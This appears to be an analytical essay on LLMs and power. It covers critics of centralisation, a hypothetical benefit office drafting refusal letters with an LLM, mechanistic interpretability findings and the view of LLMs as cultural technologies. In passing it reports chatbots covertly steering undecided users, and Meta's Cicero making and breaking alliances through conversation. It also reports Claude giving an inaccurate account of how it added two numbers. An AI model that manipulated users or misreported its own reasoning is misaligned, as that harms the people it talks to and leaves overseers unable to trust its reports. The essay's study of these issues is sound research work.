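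Chaudhary and Penn offer as their proof of concept Cicero, a program Meta announced in 2022 that plays the board game Diplomacy about as well as people do. Players talk privately to make and break alliances. One part of the program chose a plan, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small even then, wrote messages to suit it. This shows that a machine can use conversation to pursue a goal. However, Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can be trained by trial and error, and every player knows that the others want to win. A political campaign gets much slower and noisier feedback. Chaudhary and Penn also speculate that the name "Cicero" reveals an ambition at Meta to sell or host influence campaigns, but the name is very weak evidence of that.

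The paper groups these examples under "modulatory power", a term it takes from the media theorist David Savat. Under what Michel Foucault called disciplinary power, people behave because they know somebody may be watching. Modulatory power works by recording what people do without their noticing, predicting their next step and intervening when they are undecided, so that control "masquerades as choice". If so, asking users whether a chatbot has steered them will not reveal much. The proper test of how far LLMs persuade is a trial that compares users with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

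### Who decides what a model says

The AI Now Institute attributes the small number of leading developers to how the technology improved. Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had both, and they moved quickly to hire the researchers. The "bigger-is-better" approach then suited the firms that could afford it, and they had good reason to keep the field committed to it.

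In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) argued that people can judge machines by the forms of power and authority they embody, as well as by their efficiency. He held that some technologies practically require a certain political arrangement, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. Others could fit several arrangements, and somebody has chosen one. The Stanford Social Innovation Review suggests that AI is the more flexible kind, because open-source projects show that development does not require a monopoly. It adds that these projects still depend on data hosting and large-scale computing that they do not control.

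The premise that developers decide what models say is harder to defend. Chaudhary and Penn themselves describe LLMs as "fundamentally unstable" software that can fail in unknown ways, which would make them unreliable instruments of control. Developers can make some kinds of answer more likely through post-training, but they do not approve each sentence. The paper also cites research showing that short, carefully chosen prompts can determine what an LLM writes next, so anyone who can type a prompt has some control too.

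The developer probably had most influence over the refusal letter's tone, but the caseworker typed "refuse", so the power to refuse stayed with the benefit office. If the office ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it could gain power over claimants while giving almost none to a technology company. The AI Now Institute says both that AI concentrates power in the hands of Big Tech and that automated systems concentrate it "among the deployers of the tech". These are different kinds of centralisation, and evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

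### Decisions without an accountable author

Weizenbaum had seen how readily people trust a machine that writes. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He expected anyone who saw its simple rules to realise that it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

By 1972 Weizenbaum was worried about computers that make decisions. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* warns that "no human is any longer responsible" for what the machine says, so that questions of justice no longer arise and nobody has any basis for a challenge. *The Limits of Computation* connects this worry with his dislike of programs that pretend to feel sympathy. The refusal letter raises both concerns, because it says that the office understands the claimant's disappointment but doesn't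 name anyone she can write to.

Bender disagrees with Weizenbaum on one important point. She thinks automation makes responsibility harder to trace but does not remove it. She cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four reasons why it becomes hard to trace, all of which could apply to the benefit office. Many people contributed to the system, the software licence disclaims liability, everyone accepts that programs have bugs, and it is easy to blame the computer when something goes wrong.

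Garibay-Petersen and colleagues agree with Bender. They quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who says that a woman turned down for a job by a sexist program is subject to the power of those who wrote it and those who chose to use it. If responsibility has really disappeared, the only remedy is to keep machines away from such decisions, but if people have merely hidden it, a law could require the office to name an official who must defend each refusal.

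Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Bender cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish observed that when a largely automated system fails, people often blame the pilot or technician closest to it, which protects the organisation that built or bought it. A caseworker with two minutes per letter could easily be blamed in the same way. Requiring a human to approve every decision would not help her, and might make her easier to blame.

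Nothing described so far depends on LLMs. The best candidate for what LLMs add comes from the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio, whom Bender quotes. He calls them "pretext generators", useful for justifying actions that nobody wants to answer for. An LLM can give the claimant reasons in the office's official style, whereas a scoring program gives her a number.

Reasons might help a claimant, because she would know what to dispute in a letter that cites her income in March but not in one that gives only "score: 43". This depends on whether the office would change its decision if the reason turned out to be wrong. If a caseworker can type "refuse" again and get a different reason within seconds, she will gain nothing by winning the argument about March. One could test this by counting how often the office paid the benefit after a successful challenge to the stated reason, and how often it refused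 again on new grounds.

### What the term "artificial intelligence" does

Bender's article is mainly about the name "artificial intelligence". She argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the beginning. John McCarthy and his co-authors used it in a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. The term grouped problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons, and it separated their work from the rival field of cybernetics. Today it covers protein-folding programs, chess programs, chatbots, and software that supposedly recognises criminals from photographs of their faces.

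Bender argues that calling many different technologies "AI" helps salespeople. Readers normally make sense of a text by imagining what its author meant, and they do the same when a chatbot wrote it, so the chatbot seems to have a mind. Other products labelled "AI" then seem more credible too. The label also attracts investment, which Bender illustrates with an estimate that $252.3 billion was invested in AI globally in 2024. An experimenter could test whether the label adds credibility by describing the same face-scanning product to some people as "AI" and to others as "statistical software", then asking how far they would rely on it.

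One of Bender's supporting claims is out of date. She writes that the systems under the label are all separate and built for particular purposes, so their apparent generality is an illusion. That is true of protein-folding and chess programs, but a single LLM can now translate, write software and prove theorems. The label still misleads buyers of the face-scanning product, because an LLM's abilities don't make that product more accurate.

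Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also study the term, but they focus more on how it closes off political choices. They borrow the historian Reinhart Koselleck's idea of a "mobilising" concept, one that describes a future and helps to bring it about. They read 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who expected catastrophe and five by critics of both, and three presented several views.

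Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found four recurring themes in the texts. The texts compared machine intelligence with human intelligence and spoke of "humanity" as if AI would affect everyone alike. They described AI as an agent and people as merely reacting to it. The enthusiasts in particular treated market competition as the natural way to develop AI. The texts also presented change as so fast that someone must act at once. Even the critics called for urgent action, though against the companies' present conduct. The researchers argue that this urgency favours experts and companies, because elections and public debate are slow.

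The study shows how influential people talked about AI in 2023, but not whether legislators or voters acted differently as a result. Its technical evidence is also out of date. It disputes claims of rapid progress by citing GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic, but LLMs have since solved open problems in mathematics, so some of the urgency was better founded than the paper allows. This does not affect the paper's argument that more accurate systems would still leave open who should answer for their mistakes.

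### Alkhatib's definition of AI

Alkhatib proposes replacing technical definitions of AI. He starts from three questions that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest for deciding whether something counts as AI. Would a person need creative effort or training to do the task? Did the system's behaviour emerge from examples or a search rather than a developer's explicit instructions? Does the system make decisions with some autonomy and flexibility? An LLM that drafts refusal letters would probably qualify on all three.

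According to Bender's account of the essay, Alkhatib objects that these questions are about how a system is built, when what matters is how people think about it and use it. Talk of a system's autonomy helps take power away from the people who have to deal with it. He therefore defines AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised institutions. People can recognise the project from their own experience, because it overrides them on the subjects they know best. The claimant, for example, knows that her payment in March was a one-off. If the office trusts the letter's account of her income over hers, then on Alkhatib's definition she has encountered AI, and she can recognise it without knowing what a neural network is.

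He makes a similar point by comparing handguns and stun guns. An engineer would describe them very differently, because one fires a bullet and the other delivers an electric shock. But both are weapons, and a person threatened with either understands what matters about it without studying ballistics or electricity. It is a separate question whether this kind of similarity can explain how a machine works as well as what people do with it.

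The definition has an advantage over the three technical questions because it groups together systems that affect people in similar ways. If an office used both an LLM and a simple scoring formula to dismiss what claimants say, the definition would put both in the same category, so a company couldn't escape criticism by changing the algorithm.

But Alkhatib's definition also builds in the conclusion that critics want to prove. Suppose the tenants' charity uses the same LLM to write appeals, and more claimants win. This would seem to count against the claim that LLMs mainly centralise power, but the definition allows the reply that the charity's use is not part of the project and so is not AI. If "AI" means a project of centralisation, it is trivially true that AI centralises power, and we learn nothing about LLMs. To test the claim, a researcher would have to identify LLMs by some other feature,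 such as next-token prediction, and then count how often their use moves authority upwards.

### Whether the technology has to work

The critics disagree about whether a machine must work well to centralise power. The AI Now Institute says its warnings hold "whether or not the technology even works well". Bender likewise says the "parlor trick" of fluent text has persuaded investors without good evidence that the systems are reliable.

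Winner's essay gives an early example. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory to break the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then McCormick had broken the union.

Weizenbaum's best example, however, depends on the computer working. In an interview with ben-Aaron (1985), *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, he called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". Around 1960 he had worked on the Bank of America's computer system, the first at any American bank. Banks then faced a rapidly growing number of cheques, and without computers they might have had to decentralise. The computer processed the cheques and made that unnecessary, so existing institutions kept their power. If it had processed them unreliably,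 the banks would have needed another solution, perhaps decentralisation.

Chaudhary and Penn's argument also mostly depends on the technology working, because a chatbot can't steer people unless it persuades them. Institutions can still use a failing system as an excuse, as long as people believe in it or have no way to object. If the benefit office's letters were full of mistakes, the office would soon need its caseworkers back if claimants could easily appeal, but it could carry on refusing people for years if appeals were expensive.

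Better models therefore weaken one version of the argument and strengthen the other. If an LLM assesses claims accurately, it is harder to argue that the office relies on it because it has been tricked. But the office then has less need for experienced caseworkers, who might have objected to a harsh new rule, and its managers can apply that rule to every claimant on the same day.

The critics also disagree about motives. The AI Now Institute mostly explains the industry's direction by the commercial interests of large firms. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a discussion hosted by Hendrix (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres said that profit is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres argued that their founders were inspired by a belief that superintelligent machines would bring either utopia or extinction, and that investors hoping for profit came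 later. If Torres is right, removing the profit would not be enough to change what these companies build.

Alkhatib's word "project" suggests that somebody is trying to centralise power. Bender compares his approach with the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's saying, "The purpose of a system is what it does", which makes intentions irrelevant. By Beer's standard, if the benefit office bought its LLM to shorten waiting times and the main result was fewer appeals, the system's purpose is to reduce appeals. This leaves open whether the office keeps paying for the LLM because appeals have fallen, or would keep it even if they rose.

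## The view that the explanation lies inside the model

Something inside the network has to turn the caseworker's prompt into a letter, whatever the benefit office's reasons for keeping its LLM. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify it and check their explanations by altering the parts they think are responsible. They argue that neither the training task nor the style of the letter is enough to determine how the network produced the letter, because very different mechanisms could do the same job.

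Unlike people who study brains or institutions, they can also record every number in the network, change any of them, and run the same prompt again. The adviser at the tenants' charity would need hundreds of claimants to test the effect of one sentence, but an interpretability researcher can rerun the computation just before "unable" as often as she likes. Her difficulty is that nothing labels the numbers with what they represent.

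### Features and superposition

The network behind most LLMs is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and the layers between them process it using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

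Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so collecting the passages that activate a neuron often fails to show how to label it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute these mixed responses partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. The unit to label is therefore a feature, a direction or pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable.

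Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has only two neurons but has to represent three topics. It can give each topic a direction on a flat plane, 120 degrees from the others:

$$\text{housing} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{football} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{cookery} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read how strongly a topic is present, the network multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. A text about housing alone gives 1 for housing and −0.5 for each of the other topics, which is correct if the network ignores negative readings. A text about both housing and football produces the activity (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two topics reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once. The first neuron is hard to label by itself because all three topics affect it.

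### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites the LLM's activity, $x$, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\hat{x}$ is the activity rebuilt from the features, training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, and the researchers choose its weight, $\lambda$. The strengths cannot be negative. The dictionary's directions have a fixed length, so the autoencoder cannot lower the penalty simply by shrinking every strength.

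Suppose five features at strength 1 would rebuild some activity perfectly, while a single feature at strength 1 would leave an error of 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.5 for the five features and 0.4 for the single one, so training favours the single feature. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the losses are 0.25 and 0.35, so training favours the five. The features that researchers find therefore depend partly on the $\lambda$ they chose, which is one reason to test each feature separately.

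Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe three such tests, using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive to the bridge, activating for pictures of it and for descriptions in many languages. It was also specific, since only that bridge activated it most strongly, which distinguishes it from a general feature for bridges or landmarks. Finally, it affected the model's output. When Anthropic amplified it and a user asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

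### Circuits and attribution graphs

A dictionary of features does not show how one feature leads to another. To trace those links, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the LLM's neurons contribute to later layers, so researchers can replace the neurons with its features. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

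The result for a single prompt is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is the source's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For example, a feature for "income above the limit" might have an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards a feature that promotes the word "unable", so it would contribute 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A feature for "eligible", with an activity of 0.5 and a weight of −0.8, would contribute −0.4. If these are the only influences, the "unable" feature receives a total of 0.8. A set of connected features that carries out a step like this is called a circuit.

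Real graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues prune them, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of features usually remain, and researchers sort these into groups by hand. In the simplified graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path runs from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to "Austin". A second path runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model reaches the answer both in two steps and directly.

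### Why an intervention shows more than a correlation

Suppose a feature is active whenever the benefit office's model writes "unable". The feature may have no effect on the choice of that word, because "refuse" in the caseworker's prompt could separately cause both, just as low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Reading more refusals would not show whether the feature has an effect. A researcher can test this by running the same prompt with and without the feature turned down and comparing the probabilities of "unable", since the prompt cannot account for any difference between the two runs. Statisticians distinguish $P(\text{unable} \mid f)$, the probability given that the feature happens to have strength $f$, from $P(\text{unable} \mid do(f))$, the probability when somebody sets it to $f$.

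Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as it should if its answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked first for a correlation and then intervened, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged its internal activations to get a direction for each emotion. They also had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and lower if they activated the "hostile" one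 (−0.74).

Sofroniew and colleagues then added these directions to the model's internal activity while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model would otherwise choose an activity over some rival half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the size of the original correlation predicted the size of the effect well. The added directions were large, each about half the normal size of the model's total internal activity at those layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the directions can alter the model's choices, but weaker evidence of how much they do so in ordinary use.

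### Planning a rhyme

Because an LLM writes one token at a time, it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues expected this when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write the next one. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph contradicted them. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then made "rabbit" more probable at the end of that line. They also activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable earlier in the line.

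The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became much more probable as the last word. Making the same change at any other token had no such effect, so they were also right that the model plans at the line break.

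They then activated either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, the unaltered model continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but does not rhyme. In one published example, activating "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so that feature probably represents the animal as well as the word.

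Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model sometimes improvises. The result therefore does not show that the model always plans, but one clear case is enough to refute the argument that a program which outputs one token at a time cannot prepare for later ones. Weatherby's "poetic heat map" could explain why "rabbit" is a likely word near "carrot" and "grab it", but not why changing the planned word matters only at the line break.

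### Adding two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths through its network, rather than by the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, writing 5 and carrying 1. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another path handles only the final digits, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and produces a final digit of 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

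The final-digit feature is also active in texts with no visible sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted 38 or 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36.

In an intervention on this citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Their explanation predicts this change, since 9 and 9 make 18. The change would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised the citation.

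When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Nothing in the attribution graph matches these steps. The model had learnt from human writing how people explain a sum, and had separately learnt a way to do one. Its explanation is what rhetoricians call a commonplace, a stock passage that suits any addition. A model's explanation of why it refused a claim may be unreliable for the same reason.

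Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these successes from a larger number of attempts. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of the mechanism.

### What a model can put into words

The strongest result of 2026 concerns the gap between what a network represents and what it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study published by Anthropic in July, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a model's internal activity is disposed to make it say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activity at one token, $h_{\ell,t}$, would alter the final layer at that token and every later one, $h_{\text{final},t'}$. They then averaged over a thousand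 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of its typical effect on the output. The model's last step can turn this estimate into a ranked list of words. The average is meant to separate a general readiness to mention something from the role that thing plays in one particular sentence.

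When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked highly on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the representation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

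In another test, the model was given a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers simply had it continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear on the lens's lists. When they asked which part of speech should come next, the word appeared on them at three places in the same passage. The network had used the grammatical fact both times but had made its name available for a report only when asked. The mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition therefore seems to be one case of a more general pattern.

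When the researchers suppressed these reportable representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is a problem for any version of the rhetorical view that equates an LLM's reasoning with its fluency. Weatherby could still draw some support from the finding, because the representations that support reasoning resembled unspoken words. But the lens is biased in his favour. It searches for representations by their effect on words, and only for those that fit in a single token, so it could miss a wordless step in the reasoning.

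The study compares these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available across the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two leading proponents of the theory, find several close similarities in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their questions prompted some of the study's later experiments. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported in October that some tokens added a great deal of noise to the average used by the tool. They also reported that a revised version, which groups similar activity and largely discards the worst groups, finds intermediate steps more reliably.

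### Neurons for metaphor and sarcasm

If an LLM can recognise or produce a figure of speech, some part of its network must make that possible. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm, and to six emotions, in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They counted how often each neuron was active for each rhetorical device and selected the 1% whose activity was most concentrated on particular devices. These neurons were mostly in the top few of the model's 32 layers.

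They measured concentration by entropy, where $P_r$ is the share of tokens in texts using device $r$ that activate the neuron:

$$H = -\sum_{r} P_r \log P_r$$

A low score is supposed to mean that a neuron is selective. But if the researchers used the formula as printed, without rescaling the four shares to add up to one, neurons that are rarely active would also score low. A neuron active for one token in 10,000 in each of the four devices would score about 0.004. One active for half the tokens in metaphors and 1% of those in each of the other three devices would score about 0.48, although it is far more selective.

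For the interventions, Zheng and colleagues instead chose the neurons whose average activity differed most between sentences with and without the device. They first set these neurons to zero, which should have made the model worse at recognising the device, but the model got better at recognising three of the four devices. They then reduced each neuron's activity in proportion to its usual strength, which they call adaptive masking, and accuracy fell on the original tests and on other datasets.

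| Change in accuracy (%) | Set to zero | Adaptive masking | Adaptive masking, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | +3.37 | −7.29 | −6.79 |
| Hyperbole | +4.49 | −13.48 | −14.27 |
| Humour | +10.67 | −4.28 | −5.96 |
| Sarcasm | −4.17 | −10.61 | −11.63 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that other neurons take over when these are switched off completely. That is plausible, but their procedure made a fall in accuracy likely, because they strengthened the masking whenever it failed to reduce accuracy on a practice set. Accuracy also fell on fresh data, so the damage was not limited to the practice set, but masking enough neurons of any kind might damage a model. A better test would be to mask the same number of randomly chosen neurons to the same degree and see whether recognition of metaphor fell as much.

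Activating the neurons had the opposite effect, causing the model to label ordinary sentences as metaphors or sarcasm. Activating the hyperbole neurons also helped it recognise all six emotions, which Zheng and colleagues explain by saying that hyperbole tends to intensify feeling.

This work suggests that rhetoric and mechanism need not compete, since an account of the network can explain a figure of speech. But the tests examine how a model recognises rhetorical devices in other people's sentences. They do not show that the same neurons make a model write hyperbole, and they cannot show whether hyperbole persuades a claimant to drop her appeal.

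### Beckmann and Queloz on imitation

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue against the idea that LLMs merely imitate understanding using superficial statistics. In its simplest form, the idea is that an LLM is a vast version of Shannon's look-up table, which counts how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a". They first reply that we can infer little about how a network performs a task from knowing that it was trained on it, just as students can pass the same exam by memorising answers or by working out the principles.

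They also point to "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples, makes no visible progress for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds on examples it has never seen. Measures of the network's complexity fall at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a short rule. We would not expect this from a table of counts. But the clearest examples come from small networks that learn narrow tasks such as arithmetic with remainders, so grokking is better evidence of what training can produce than of what it usually produces in an LLM.

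Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each a way of making connections. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and tracks changes in those facts. Principled understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a circuit that captures the rule behind them.

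Lindsey and colleagues provide good evidence for the first kind. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the languages seemed to share, 20 were active in all three. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found with an English prompt, and the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. They had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength, so this is another case where an intervention provides stronger evidence of what a circuit can do than of what it usually does.

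Addition is harder to classify. The model has memorised a table for pairs of final digits, yet it also applies the table to citations and astronomical records. It combines the table with an estimate, which is not how schools teach addition. Beckmann and Queloz call this use of several methods at once "parallel mechanisms", and conclude that an LLM's understanding is radically different from ours.

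Their argument refutes the idea that an LLM is a table of word counts, but it has less force against more careful critics. Bender's complaint was that nobody meant anything by the text, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't change that. Weatherby already thinks an LLM contains a rich structure of relations between signs, and he could accept every circuit as part of it. Someone might also define imitation as producing what people would have written, by whatever means. The features and circuits would then be how the network imitates, and finding them could not show that it does anything else.

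### How much of a model researchers can explain

The gaps are large. The best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts, though they made the test harder by leaving out the cases where the original was most confident. For a given prompt, they add back whatever activity the features fail to reproduce, but these corrections have no interpretation. The graphs also show what information attention moves between tokens but not why. In the test with opposites, the graph could not show an important step from "opposite" to "large" because it ran through attention.

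Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. It is unclear how anyone would measure such a percentage, but few researchers would say the true figure is high.

How much this matters depends on the question. A pharmacologist can show how aspirin relieves pain without understanding most of the body, and a researcher might likewise show that the income figure led the benefit office's model to write "unable". It is much harder to show that nothing in the network responded to the claimant's surname, because that requires searching the whole network. Lindsey and colleagues accept this limit, saying that finding no problem in a model with their methods should only slightly reduce the suspicion that it is dangerous. An easier way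 to test whether the surname affects the letter is to change it in the prompt and compare the results.

Worse, an explanation may look convincing but be wrong. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters, which have learnt nothing, and found that the usual scores often fail to distinguish the resulting features from a trained network's. An autoencoder may also split one concept between several features. A replacement model can reach the right answer differently from the original model, which is why Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to interventions that change the original's output. A label such as "planning" can itself be persuasive because it brings to mind everything people do when they plan, even though the experiment may support only one or two of those things.

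Some researchers reply that the extra network causes the trouble, and that the neurons were readable all along. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they studied the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step increased the model's prediction penalty by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons that mattered had one main function. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would become active in a passage. However, that accuracy was measured using random text for comparison, and distinguishing passages on similar subjects is harder.

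Nick Cammarata, one of the Goodfire researchers, had made the general argument in a 26,000-word blog post a few weeks earlier. His example was a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. It was detecting a V shape that the two share, though it had seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. The later study provides evidence for the argument in one model, though Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that do have several unrelated functions.

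In "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the search for mechanisms. They argue that LLMs are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress such a system into a mechanism small enough for a person to grasp. They would start with large patterns of activity and work downwards only where that helps. The addition circuit shows that a person can grasp the mechanism behind some behaviour, but Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict the lack of satisfying insight on three-quarters of prompts. Some of the best recent work also fits their advice fairly well. Sofroniew and colleagues began with whole emotions, and the Jacobian lens reads a layer's activity all at once.

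The largest research groups have moved in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks completely, but it now favours work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model does not mention and finding its cause.

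Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with failure. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps, so researchers learn less from reading their text, and investigators increasingly need to know why a model did something it should not have. A partial explanation may be enough for this, if somebody can test it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes handing the slow work of labelling features to LLMs. Researchers who rely on those labels will also have to test them by intervention, since an LLM's description of a circuit may be plausible but wrong, like its description of carrying the 1.

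## The view that language models are cultural and social technologies

An attribution graph might show that a feature for "income above the limit" made the word "unable" more probable in the refusal letter. The network contains that link because officials in other offices wrote such letters to people who earned too much, and a developer trained the model on them. Some scholars think the main thing to understand about LLMs is that they let people use what other people have already written. Like the critics of power, these scholars explain LLMs in social terms, but they don't think the main effect of LLMs is to centralise power.

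*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, sets out this position. Henry Farrell, the political scientist who reviewed Weatherby's book, wrote it with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue against the idea that large models are intelligent agents, or soon will be.

### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

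Farrell and colleagues think LLMs are both cultural and social technologies. A cultural technology changes how knowledge passes between people, as writing, print and internet search have done. A social technology reorganises relations between people, as markets, bureaucracies and elections do.

An LLM resembles a library because both give people access to what others have written. Its resemblance to a market is less obvious and depends on an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. When drought ruins the wheat harvest, the price of flour rises, which gives a baker enough reason to use less even if he doesn't know about the drought. The price summarises what thousands of farmers and merchants know, but nobody could tell from it that there had been a drought. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy". They think an LLM is a lossy summary of written culture, which people can then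 rearrange, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

Summaries can do harm by leaving things out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Farrell and colleagues expect LLMs to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training text and least accurate about rare ones. They would therefore expect an LLM to be more likely to make a mistake about the claimant with the one-off payment if nearly everyone over the limit in the training letters really was ineligible.

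On this view, whether a technology is cultural doesn't depend on how large its effects are. Steam engines transformed culture without being a cultural technology, and a new cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have only limited effects.

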